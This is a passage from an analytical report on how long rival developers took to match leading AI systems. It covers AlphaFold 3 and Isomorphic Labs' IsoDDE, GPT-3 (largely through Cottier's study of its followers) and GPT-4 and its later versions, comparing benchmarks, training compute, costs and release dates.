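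The earlier replicas were much weaker on antibodies. In *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, Aureka AI Research (2026) tested its own model, OpenDDE, against others on 164 recently published antibody complexes. Protenix-v1 succeeded on 50.0%, Boltz-1 on 25.0%, OpenFold3 on 21.9% and Chai-1 on 16.7%. These results deserve some caution because Aureka developed one of the models tested, but the differences are large and agree with the outside results on Boltz-1 and Chai-1. OpenFold3 reproduces AlphaFold 3's design far more closely than its accuracy on antibodies.

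### Isomorphic Labs' proprietary engine

By the time open models had caught up with AlphaFold 3, Isomorphic Labs had a better system, the Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), which it announced on 10 February 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). On Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that tests whether models can handle unfamiliar ligands and binding sites, the company reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 in the category least like the training data. It also reported that IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many high-quality antibody predictions as AlphaFold 3 on a test set of 334.

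Outsiders cannot check these results because IsoDDE has no public access, as *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* complains. Isomorphic Labs also did not explain the method. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called the system a major advance and said its success with unfamiliar molecules suggested "something pretty novel". Diego del Alamo, a biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic Labs had been seeking access to pharmaceutical companies' private data, and that outsiders could not tell how much this had contributed. Gabriele Corso, one of Boltz-2's developers, did not think private data had been essential, because his team was still making gains with public data. If he is right, rivals should be able to catch up without buying data or persuading drug companies to share it.

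Aureka AI Research described OpenDDE in July 2026 as the first openly licensed model reported to reach IsoDDE's level. Aureka's evidence is about antibodies, and even there its own comparison shows OpenDDE still behind IsoDDE. Aureka reported 70.0% on FoldBench's antibody pairs, while Jang and colleagues got 59.4% when they ran the model, though the two groups may have used different settings. OpenDDE did worse than AlphaFold 3 with ligands.

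IsoDDE made its most striking gain on the hardest ligand cases in Runs N' Poses, where the open models have barely improved. On these cases, Jang and colleagues measured 28.9% for AlphaFold 3, 27.8% for ESMFold2 and 21.1% for Protenix-v1. They also built a system that combines the internal representations of four models, but the best version they reported only equalled AlphaFold 3's score. By early December 2026, almost ten months after IsoDDE was announced, no published system had matched it across its range, though a private company might have done so without disclosing it.

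On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced $5 billion in new funding and said it was expanding IsoDDE. A rival that matched the February results would therefore still not know how far behind it was.

### What withholding the code delayed

| Follower | Result | Time since the leader's announcement | What outsiders had from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | Less accurate than AlphaFold 2 | 7.5 months | Conference presentation |
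| OpenFold, June 2022 (data release) | Equal to AlphaFold 2 | About 19 months (11 from the paper) | Paper, code to run the model, weights |
| Boltz-1, November 2024 | Equal to AlphaFold 3 on its developers' tests, but behind on antibodies | 6 months | Paper, and code for the last few days |
| SeedFold, December 2025 | Ahead on antibodies by its developers' figures | 19 months | Paper, code to run the model, restricted weights |
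| ESMFold2, May 2026 | Equal to AlphaFold 3 on an outside test | 24.5 months | Paper, code to run the model, restricted weights |

The attempts to match AlphaFold 2 suggest that a skilled team can make rapid progress from an outline of the method, but needs more than that to match the leader. Nobody published an equal to AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind released the details. It is impossible to know how long RoseTTAFold's developers would have needed to match AlphaFold 2 without those details, because the two systems' papers came out on the same day.

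The lack of code hardly slowed rivals in copying AlphaFold 3's design. HelixFold3 and Chai-1 appeared before DeepMind released its code, and Boltz-1 appeared too soon afterwards to have depended on it. Companies that wanted a system they could use and modify freely waited about six months for Boltz-1.

Training seems a more likely cause of the antibody gap than missing code, because the gap lasted for about a year after DeepMind released the code. Jang and colleagues write that models of this type share a similar design and differ mainly in their training data, objectives and settings. When Aureka AI Research plotted antibody accuracy against estimated training scale for six models, accuracy rose with scale, though not every model fit the trend. DeepMind released code for running AlphaFold 3 but not for training it, so rivals had to work out the training from the paper and pay for it themselves.

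The licence has also made the catch-up interval harder to measure. *IntFold* (2025) copied AlphaFold 3's scores from FoldBench because the licence terms prevented its developers from running the model. *BioEmu2* (2026) leaves AlphaFold 3 out of its comparison for the same reason, two and a half years after the model came out. A rival may therefore have matched AlphaFold 3 in less than the 19 to 24 months, before anyone ran the test.

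IsoDDE is the first system in this series whose developer has withheld the method as well as the code. No rival has matched it on ligands in ten months. That might mean that withholding the method slows rivals, but it is too early to say, because they took longer than that to match AlphaFold 3 on antibodies even with its paper.

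## Large language models after GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3's design in a May 2020 paper but did not release the trained weights. The design was mostly an enlarged version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, so rivals could match it without finding a new method if they decided that a much larger model was worth millions of dollars of computing and could train it successfully.

### What was new about GPT-3

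Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Before GPT-3, they usually had to retrain such a model on thousands of examples of each task they wanted it to do. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put the examples in the prompt instead. They typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and left its weights unchanged. This worked well on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several, compared with an earlier best of 68.0%. The examples probably helped by making clear that the answer was a single word. GPT-3 still struggled with some other tasks, including certain reading comprehension tests.

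To see how much size mattered, Brown and colleagues trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. A model's loss L measures how badly it predicts text. It fell as training compute C rose, following a power law:

L = a · C^(−b), where a and b are constants.

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. Researchers had already found this pattern in smaller models, and it held over a further hundredfold increase in compute with little or no deviation. A company could now estimate how much better a larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

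GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and otherwise works in much the same way. Participants at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that its new abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

### How Cottier traced the followers

Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities is the fullest account of what followed GPT-3. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was a dense network (one that uses all its weights for every token), was trained to predict text, and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. He found 13 such models up to September 2022, including GPT-3.

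Cottier then studied nine models closely. Seven were GPT-3-like, and he included two weaker ones because they were interesting for other reasons. One of these was GPT-NeoX-20B, built by EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that had set out to replicate GPT-3. Where possible, he dated a model by when its developer finished training it. He worked from papers and interviews or emails with about 30 experts, and many of his figures are estimates whose ranges span a factor of ten.

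### Gopher

DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, was the first model that Cottier judged better than GPT-3. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) write in *Scaling Language Models* that they collected its web data in November 2020 and trained it for 38 days in November and December. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Gopher beat the best earlier language model on 100 of 124 tasks, and some of those earlier models were newer than GPT-3. It improved least in mathematics and logic.

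DeepMind published these results a year later and never released the model. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which gives four possible intervals.

| Start date | To the end of Gopher's training, December 2020 | To the Gopher paper, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finishes training GPT-3, about October 2019 | 14 months | 26 months |
| OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | 7 months | 18.5 months |

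Cottier's seven-month figure measures how fast DeepMind responded to public news. OpenAI's lead in building a model of this quality was longer, at 14 months if his guess is right.

A laboratory starting from scratch would have needed more than seven months to respond. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined from OpenAI in October 2019. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

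The delay in publication also led outsiders to underestimate the state of the field. In September 2021, forecasters in a prize competition expected the best MMLU score to be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Gopher, which DeepMind had finished training nine months before the forecast, scored 60.0%, between the two predictions.

### Other models of the same kind

Several other developers announced large language models before DeepMind revealed Gopher. The table shows when each model became public and how it probably compares with GPT-3. Most of these comparisons are Cottier's judgements.

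| Model | Developer | Announced | Months after the GPT-3 paper | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | April 2021 | 11 | Weaker |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 12 | Unclear |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 14.5 | Similar or slightly better |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | October 2021 | 16.5 | Better |
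| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 18.5 | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 | Weaker |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 23 | About equal |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international collaboration | July 2022 | 25.5 | Similar, not clearly better |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, China | August 2022 | 26 | Probably better |
| LLaMA | Meta | February 2023 | 33 | Better |

AI21 Labs announced its Jurassic-1 model 14.5 months after GPT-3. Rae and colleagues write that it generally outperformed GPT-3 at a very similar size. DeepMind had finished a considerably stronger model eight months before AI21's announcement but had not yet made it public, so public dates alone would probably have suggested that AI21 was the first company to match GPT-3.

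HyperCLOVA might have been earlier still. It has 204 billion parameters, but Naver released few details about it, and Cottier was only 50% confident that it was at least as powerful as GPT-3.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to training compute. PanGu-α has about 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but Cottier put its training compute at 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-3's. One reason, as Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao pointed out in a 2023 survey of Chinese language models, is that its developers trained it on about 40 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3.

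Two later Chinese models are more plausible matches. Inspur announced Yuan 1.0, with 245 billion parameters, in October 2021, and Baidu announced ERNIE 3.0 Titan, with 260 billion, that December. Cottier thought both were probably about as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English. He inferred this mainly from their training compute, since models trained in different languages are hard to compare on the same tests. If he was right, a Chinese developer publicly matched GPT-3 after 16 or 17 months. Peng Cheng Laboratory, which Ding and Xiao describe as government-sponsored, contributed to PanGu-α and supplied computing for ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

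### Why the replication took 23 months

Cottier thought access to compute was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train one. He estimated what OpenAI needed for GPT-3 and what Meta needed for its replica, OPT-175B. The brackets give his 90% ranges.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
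| All compute, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The cost of the final run fell about sevenfold, mostly because of better chips. Meta used NVIDIA's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI had used. The two chips cost about the same to rent when Cottier checked. The figures for all compute are less certain because he assumed that a whole project uses two to five times as much compute as its final run.

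Training was difficult even with better chips. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times over two months on 992 GPUs. Sometimes the loss rose sharply instead of falling, and they had to return to an earlier copy of the model and train it more slowly.

A skilled team wastes less compute on problems like these, so money and talent are partly interchangeable. Cottier estimated that only the top three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022 with about $2 million for compute, but that four people with two years' collective experience of training fairly large models could have done it with $10 million.

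Despite its wealth, Meta took 23 months to replicate GPT-3, apparently because it started late. By Cottier's estimates, the project took 78 days to produce a trained model, and the paper came out four months later. Meta must therefore have started in about October 2021, some 17 months after the GPT-3 paper, and had a trained model about 19 months after it.

The lack of published training code does not explain the wait either. Cottier thought that if OpenAI had published its code, Meta would have saved only about two weeks, and EleutherAI, which had far fewer people, about two months.

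The leading laboratories had the money, engineers and data, but Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind had lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and would improve so predictably with scale. He estimated that Google took 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with PaLM, a model it published in April 2022. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent even before OpenAI did, but she was unsure it would have been a priority.

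For this reason, Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 first among the factors that sped up its followers. Public interest surged some time after the paper came out, when people with access to OpenAI's service began posting demonstrations on Twitter. He ranked donated computing second, and it mattered most to groups without much money. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free use of its GPUs, and French research agencies contributed about €3 million of computing to BLOOM. He ranked free software for training large models third. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used code from NVIDIA's Megatron-LM.

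Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its earlier work on scaling, another developer would have built an equally capable model or discovered the scaling laws behind it within six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. Six months looks too short for building the model. DeepMind took seven months to produce Gopher with the GPT-3 paper available, and Cottier thought that knowing about GPT-3 had saved it about six months, so Gopher would otherwise have taken roughly 13. However, a laboratory could have discovered the scaling laws sooner, by training only small models.

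Cottier also asked when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3 to appear. A simple extrapolation of the growth in training compute gave a date 25 months after the real one. Adjusting for the largest models running ahead of the average cut the gap to two months, and a researcher's remark suggested about 12. Cottier's weighted average was 11 months, but the inputs differ so much that it is little more than an informed guess.

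### Whether OPT-175B equalled GPT-3

The 23-month interval is right only if OPT-175B was as good as GPT-3. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models no examples, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of 16 tasks and did worse on three, with unclear results on most of the rest. When the prompt included examples, as in the tests that made GPT-3 famous, they described average performance as similar in the text but wrote in a chart caption that OPT lagged behind.

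The researchers mostly used the GPT-3 scores OpenAI had published, so small differences in how the two teams ran the tests could account for some of the gap. They could not reproduce OpenAI's score on one reading test, even when they ran GPT-3 themselves through OpenAI's service.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, published in November 2022, describes independent tests of 30 models under the same conditions, including OPT-175B and the original GPT-3. OPT-175B was consistently among the best at predicting text. On abstract reasoning problems written in ordinary language, it scored 29.4%, beating the original GPT-3 and every other general text model except a newer one from OpenAI.

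In the same evaluation, OPT-175B scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending to a passage, when it judged each ending separately. OpenAI had reported almost the same score, 78.9%, for GPT-3 without examples. When the researchers listed the endings together, as in a multiple-choice exam, OPT-175B's score fell to 30.2%, close to guessing. Because the prompt format can change a score this much, Cottier's 2% limit cannot settle whether two models are equal unless the testers used identical prompts.

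OPT-175B seems a fair match for the GPT-3 of May 2020, and 23 months is a reasonable figure for the first open attempt to rebuild it. But it did not match what OpenAI had by 2022. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had also been trained to follow instructions, correctly answered 35.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. No other model in the comparison scored above 16%, except an OpenAI model specialised in programming. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT-175B often responded to an instruction by continuing the text as an imaginary conversation instead of carrying it out.

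Meta let anyone download the smaller OPT models, but gave OPT-175B only to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence. BLOOM, released two and a half months later, was the first model of this size that anyone could download.

The interval is longer if the rival model must be both clearly better than GPT-3 and free for anyone to download. GLM-130B, announced 26 months after the GPT-3 paper, scored about one percentage point higher than GPT-3 on MMLU and four higher on LAMBADA by its developers' figures, but users at first had to apply for the weights. In November 2022, 30 months after the paper, Cottier was 90% confident that no model met both conditions. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and again offered the weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them online within about a week. A clearly better model was therefore publicly available after a little over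 33 months.

The smaller LLaMA models also showed how much cheaper GPT-3's level had become. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann had published a more detailed formula for a model's loss:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed amount of compute a developer has to choose between a larger model and more text. By this formula, GPT-3 was much too large for the amount of text OpenAI had trained it on. Cottier used the formula to find the model that would match GPT-3's predicted loss with the least training compute. It had 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion training tokens, and needed a third of GPT-3's compute. Two months after he published this, Meta reported that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, trained on a trillion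 tokens, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Training that model took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute.

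## How long rivals took to reach GPT-4's level

OpenAI published GPT-3's design but kept GPT-4's secret. Rivals still reached GPT-4's level in about a year. The exact time depends on the test and on which version of GPT-4 they are compared with, since OpenAI released better versions while rivals were working to match the original.

### GPT-4 at its release

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares it with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and with the best language model from any other developer. Among the benchmarks in the table, HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python functions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

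| Benchmark | Best model from another developer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.7% | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 26.2% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K | 58.8% | 57.1% | 92.0% |

On MMLU, GPT-4 made fewer than half as many mistakes as GPT-3.5. Other developers' best models were at about GPT-3.5's level on two of these tests and far below it on HumanEval, so they were at least a full generation behind GPT-4. The GSM8K score somewhat overstates GPT-4's ability, because OpenAI included some of that benchmark's practice problems in the model's training data.

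GPT-4's best-known result was on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass. OpenAI put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile and GPT-3.5 at about the 10th. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile among July test-takers and the 45th among qualified lawyers. The improvement over GPT-3.5 was uneven across tests. Both models were below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and both got the same mark for essay writing on an American graduate admissions test.

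OpenAI also showed raters pairs of answers to 5,214 user prompts without telling them which model had written each answer. The raters preferred GPT-4's answer for 70.2% of the prompts. OpenAI admitted that the difference could be subtle in casual conversation.

The GPT-4 technical report leaves out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Fortune (2023) quoted Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, who complained that the 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the training data.

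OpenAI did reveal that it could predict some of GPT-4's performance in advance. It took the power law that had held for GPT-3, added a constant c for the loss that extra compute cannot remove, and fitted the curve

L = a · C^(−b) + c

to small models. None of them used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. A rival could learn from this that a very large training run need not be a gamble, but not how to carry one out. OpenAI had spent two years rebuilding its training software and had designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division. It had trained GPT-3.5 as a test run, and after training GPT-4 it spent six months adjusting the model's behaviour. Most of the work a follower would have to repeat was engineering that OpenAI had never described.

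### Three tests of "GPT-4 level"

The simplest test is whether a rival's published scores equal GPT-4's. Besides MMLU and HumanEval, developers often report GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released in November 2023. Its hardest part, Diamond, contains questions that specialists agreed on but experts in other fields got wrong after more than half an hour with full internet access. GPT-4 scored 35.7% on Diamond.

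A single benchmark can misleadingly suggest that a rival had caught up with GPT-4. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out. According to Google's *Gemini* (2023), Claude 2 scored 70.0% on HumanEval, three points more than GPT-4. But it scored 78.5% on MMLU, nearly eight points less than GPT-4, and few people considered it GPT-4's equal.

Another test is whether people like a rival's answers as much. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

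P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

By this formula, GPT-4's 70.2% in OpenAI's comparison corresponds to a lead of about 150 points over GPT-3.5. Users ask whatever they like, so a developer cannot train a model on the questions in advance. But users may reward a pleasant style, and they rarely check whether the answer to a difficult question is correct.

The last test is whether a rival model scored as high as GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, so the first match came in the spring of 2024.

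### Gemini Ultra

Google announced Gemini Ultra in early December 2023, nearly nine months after GPT-4's release, and gave the public access on 8 February 2024, nearly 11 months after the release. Google advertised an MMLU score of 90.0%, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4 and the 89.8% that the benchmark's creators had estimated for human experts.

The two models had taken the test under different conditions. GPT-4 had seen five solved examples and answered each question once, which is the standard method. Gemini Ultra had worked through each question 32 times. If enough attempts agreed, Google counted their shared answer; otherwise it used the answer the model gave without writing out any reasoning. Google chose how much agreement to require by testing each model on a separate set of questions.

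Google's report also includes fairer comparisons. With the standard method, GPT-4 led 86.4% to 83.7%. When Google applied its own method to both models, Gemini Ultra led by the same margin, 90.0% to 87.3%. Most of Gemini Ultra's gain came from the rule for when to ignore the written reasoning, since 32 attempts without that rule raised its score only from 84.0% to 85.0%.

The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks* called Google's presentation "somewhat misleading" and judged the two models on a par. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had responded within about a week. Its *Steering at the Frontier* used an even more elaborate prompting method to get 90.10% from GPT-4, 0.06 points more than Gemini Ultra, and said the work had taken a couple of days. Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* objected that this comparison was also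 unfair, because Microsoft could not try its method on Gemini Ultra.

Google's own results gave a good reason to distrust small differences in published scores. Gemini Ultra scored 87.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending to a passage, compared with 95.3% for GPT-4. After Google trained Gemini Ultra for another hundred steps on web pages related to the benchmark's practice questions, its score rose to 96.0%. The two Gemini scores came from slightly different prompts, but most of the eight-point gain probably came from the extra training, which was tiny compared with the original run.

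Gemini Ultra therefore seems to have been roughly equal to the GPT-4 of March 2023, although it did not match GPT-4 on the standard MMLU test. The Decoder suggested at the time that OpenAI might still be ahead, or that language models were approaching a limit and nobody could build one much better than GPT-4. If there had been a limit, rivals would have caught up simply because the leader had stopped improving. But the best GPQA score had risen to 59.4% by June 2024, so the best models were still improving.

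### Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, ten days short of a year after GPT-4. It was the first rival to beat GPT-4 on MMLU under the standard conditions, though by only 0.4 points. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports larger leads on HumanEval (84.9% to 67.0%) and GPQA Diamond (50.4% to 35.7%). GPT-4 was still slightly ahead on the American law school admission test (LSAT) and on two of the three parts of the graduate admissions test.

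Anthropic took GPT-4's scores mostly from OpenAI's report, which was a year old by then. Anthropic noted in a footnote that researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version released in November 2023. Using simple prompts, Microsoft had measured GPT-4 Turbo at 87.8% on HumanEval and 68.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH. Opus scored 84.9% and 60.1%, which was better than the original GPT-4 but worse than GPT-4 Turbo.

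Opus did better in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. According to ForkLog, Chatbot Arena added GPT-4 in May 2023, and versions of it led the ranking until 26 March 2024, when Opus took first place. That put Opus ahead of every version of GPT-4, including GPT-4 Turbo. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) commented that GPT-4 was over a year old and that everyone else had taken that long to catch up. Opus held first place for less than three weeks. The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported that a new version of GPT-4 had retaken the lead by 12 April, though Opus still led on long prompts.

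The Arena is also the easier test to pass. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest and cheapest of Anthropic's three new models, matched the original GPT-4 in the votes despite scoring only 75.2% on MMLU. Sonnet, the middle model, scored 79.0% on MMLU and beat the original GPT-4 in the votes. Perhaps voters valued something that MMLU does not measure, or Anthropic had become better at giving a weaker model an agreeable manner. An equal place in the Arena does not show that a model knows as much as GPT-4 or can solve problems as hard.

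### Open-weight and Chinese models

The next group of followers arrived in the second half of 2024. The developers reported the scores below, except for GPT-4's GPQA score, which comes from the benchmark's creators. The developers did not all use the same prompts, so a difference of a point or two means little.

| Model | Developer | Release | MMLU | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 86.4% | 67.0% | 35.7% |
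| Gemini Ultra | Google | 8 February 2024 | 83.7% | 74.4% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | 86.8% | 84.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 87.3% | 89.0% | 51.1% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral, France | 24 July 2024 | 84.0% | 92.0% | – |
| Grok-2 | xAI, United States | 13 August 2024 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba, China | 19 September 2024 | 86.1% | 86.6% | 49.0% |
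| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 26 December 2024 | 87.1% | – | 59.1% |

GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 Opus and Grok-2 were closed models. The other four were open-weight, although Mistral required a separate licence for commercial use. Elon Musk announced xAI, Grok-2's developer, only in July 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out. The company had a model of GPT-4's standard 13 months later.

Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to pass GPT-4 on MMLU, 16 months after GPT-4's release. Meta was already close in June 2024, when Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* listed a score of 86.1% for a version Meta had not yet released. *Open and Closed* (2026), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, gives 18 months and names Qwen as the model that caught up. But Llama passed GPT-4 two months before Qwen2.5 was released, and Qwen2.5 fell 0.3 points short of GPT-4 by the scores above,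 so 16 months seems the better figure.

RedMonk finds that a Llama model matched GPT-4 on HumanEval and MATH after 13 months. The timing suggests this was the smaller Llama 3 released in April 2024. Some open-weight models built for programming had passed GPT-4 on HumanEval earlier.

The next table gives the first rival of each kind on the standard MMLU test and in the Arena. The Arena dates are the release dates of models that ranked above the original GPT-4, though the votes came in somewhat later.

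| | Standard MMLU test | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| First closed rival | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024: 12 months | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024: 11 months |
| First open-weight rival | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024: 16 months | Command R+ (Cohere, Canada), April 2024: 13 months |
| First Chinese rival | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024: 18 months, if 0.3 points short counts | Yi-Large (01.AI), May 2024: 14 months |

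Open-weight and Chinese developers reached GPT-4's level two to six months after the first closed rival, depending on the test. That gap is much shorter than the year or so the first rival of any kind took.

They also differed greatly in how much computing they used. A training run takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the developers' figures allow a rough comparison with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4:

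- Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.8 times GPT-4's compute.
- Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, using about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or just over a third of GPT-4's compute.
- DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about a sixth.

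The first open-weight model to match GPT-4 was expensive to train, but five months later DeepSeek had trained a better one with less than a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek estimated the cost of renting chips for the run at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes staff, earlier research and failed experiments, so a newcomer would have had to pay more to reach the same point.

### Seventeen rivals by the end of 2024

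In December 2023, Willison wrote that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how to build GPT-4. A year later, in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, Willison (2024) counted 70 models from 18 organisations that ranked above the original GPT-4 in the Arena. The 18 included OpenAI itself, so 17 were rivals. Five of the rivals were Chinese: Alibaba, 01.AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Tencent.

The count overstates how many organisations could have built GPT-4. It includes Princeton University and the start-up Nexusflow, which had adapted larger companies' open-weight models instead of training their own from scratch. It also relies on the votes, which Haiku had won despite a much lower MMLU score. Still, at least a dozen organisations had trained such a model themselves, whereas Cottier had thought in 2022 only three to seven laboratories could replicate GPT-3 for about $2 million of computing.

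Models at GPT-4's level had also become much easier to run. In March 2023, Willison's laptop could only just run a GPT-3-class model. By December 2024, the same laptop could run Llama 3.3 70B, which he considered GPT-4 class, though it took up most of the memory. OpenAI's prices fell too, from $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 to $2.50 for GPT-4o, which it announced on 13 May 2024.

### Intervals to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o

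While rivals were catching up with the GPT-4 of March 2023, OpenAI improved on it twice. GPT-4 Turbo was a month old when Google announced Gemini Ultra, and by Microsoft's figures it was well ahead, scoring 87.8% on HumanEval and 68.4% on MATH, compared with 74.4% and 53.2% for Gemini Ultra. Similarly, when Fine Art reached the level of one version of AlphaGo in 2017, DeepMind already had a much stronger version.

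Anthropic's June 2024 addendum provides scores for comparing the later versions with their rivals. In the tests cited here, the models saw no solved examples and wrote out their reasoning, except on HumanEval, which requires only code.

| | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 48.0% | 53.6% | 50.4% | 59.4% |
| MMLU | 86.5% | 88.7% | 85.7% | 88.3% |
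| MATH | 72.6% | 76.6% | 60.1% | 71.1% |
| HumanEval | 87.1% | 90.2% | 84.9% | 92.0% |

Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo on only one of the four benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 20 June 2024, beat GPT-4 Turbo on three and was close on the fourth. It beat GPT-4o on two, practically tied on MMLU and clearly lost on MATH. Rivals therefore took the following times to reach each version's level.

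| OpenAI's version | Release | First closed rival | First open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 12 months (Claude 3 Opus) | 16 months (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 4.5 months by votes (Claude 3 Opus), 7.5 by scores (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 8.5 months (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 1 month, except in mathematics (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 7.5 months (DeepSeek-V3) |

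RedMonk's figures for GPT-4o are similar. Open-weight models matched it on MMLU, HumanEval and MATH within seven months, and a Llama model matched it on HumanEval in only two. Citing an annual survey of the field, *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* (Kahn, 2024) reported that by October 2024 models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta had all equalled GPT-4o or narrowly beaten it on some benchmarks.

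Rivals had much less ground to cover to match GPT-4o than to match GPT-4, so the shorter interval does not mean they became ten times faster in a little over a year. GPT-4 scored 16 points more than GPT-3.5 on MMLU, while GPT-4o scored only two more than GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude 3 Opus was already ahead of Turbo on GPQA before GPT-4o was released. Five weeks is also too short for a company to plan, train and test a new model in response to a competitor. Anthropic must have been well advanced with Claude 3.5 Sonnet when OpenAI announced GPT-4o, so the five-week interval mostly reflects two companies at nearly the same level releasing models at about the same time.

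## Reasoning models from o1 to DeepSeek-R1

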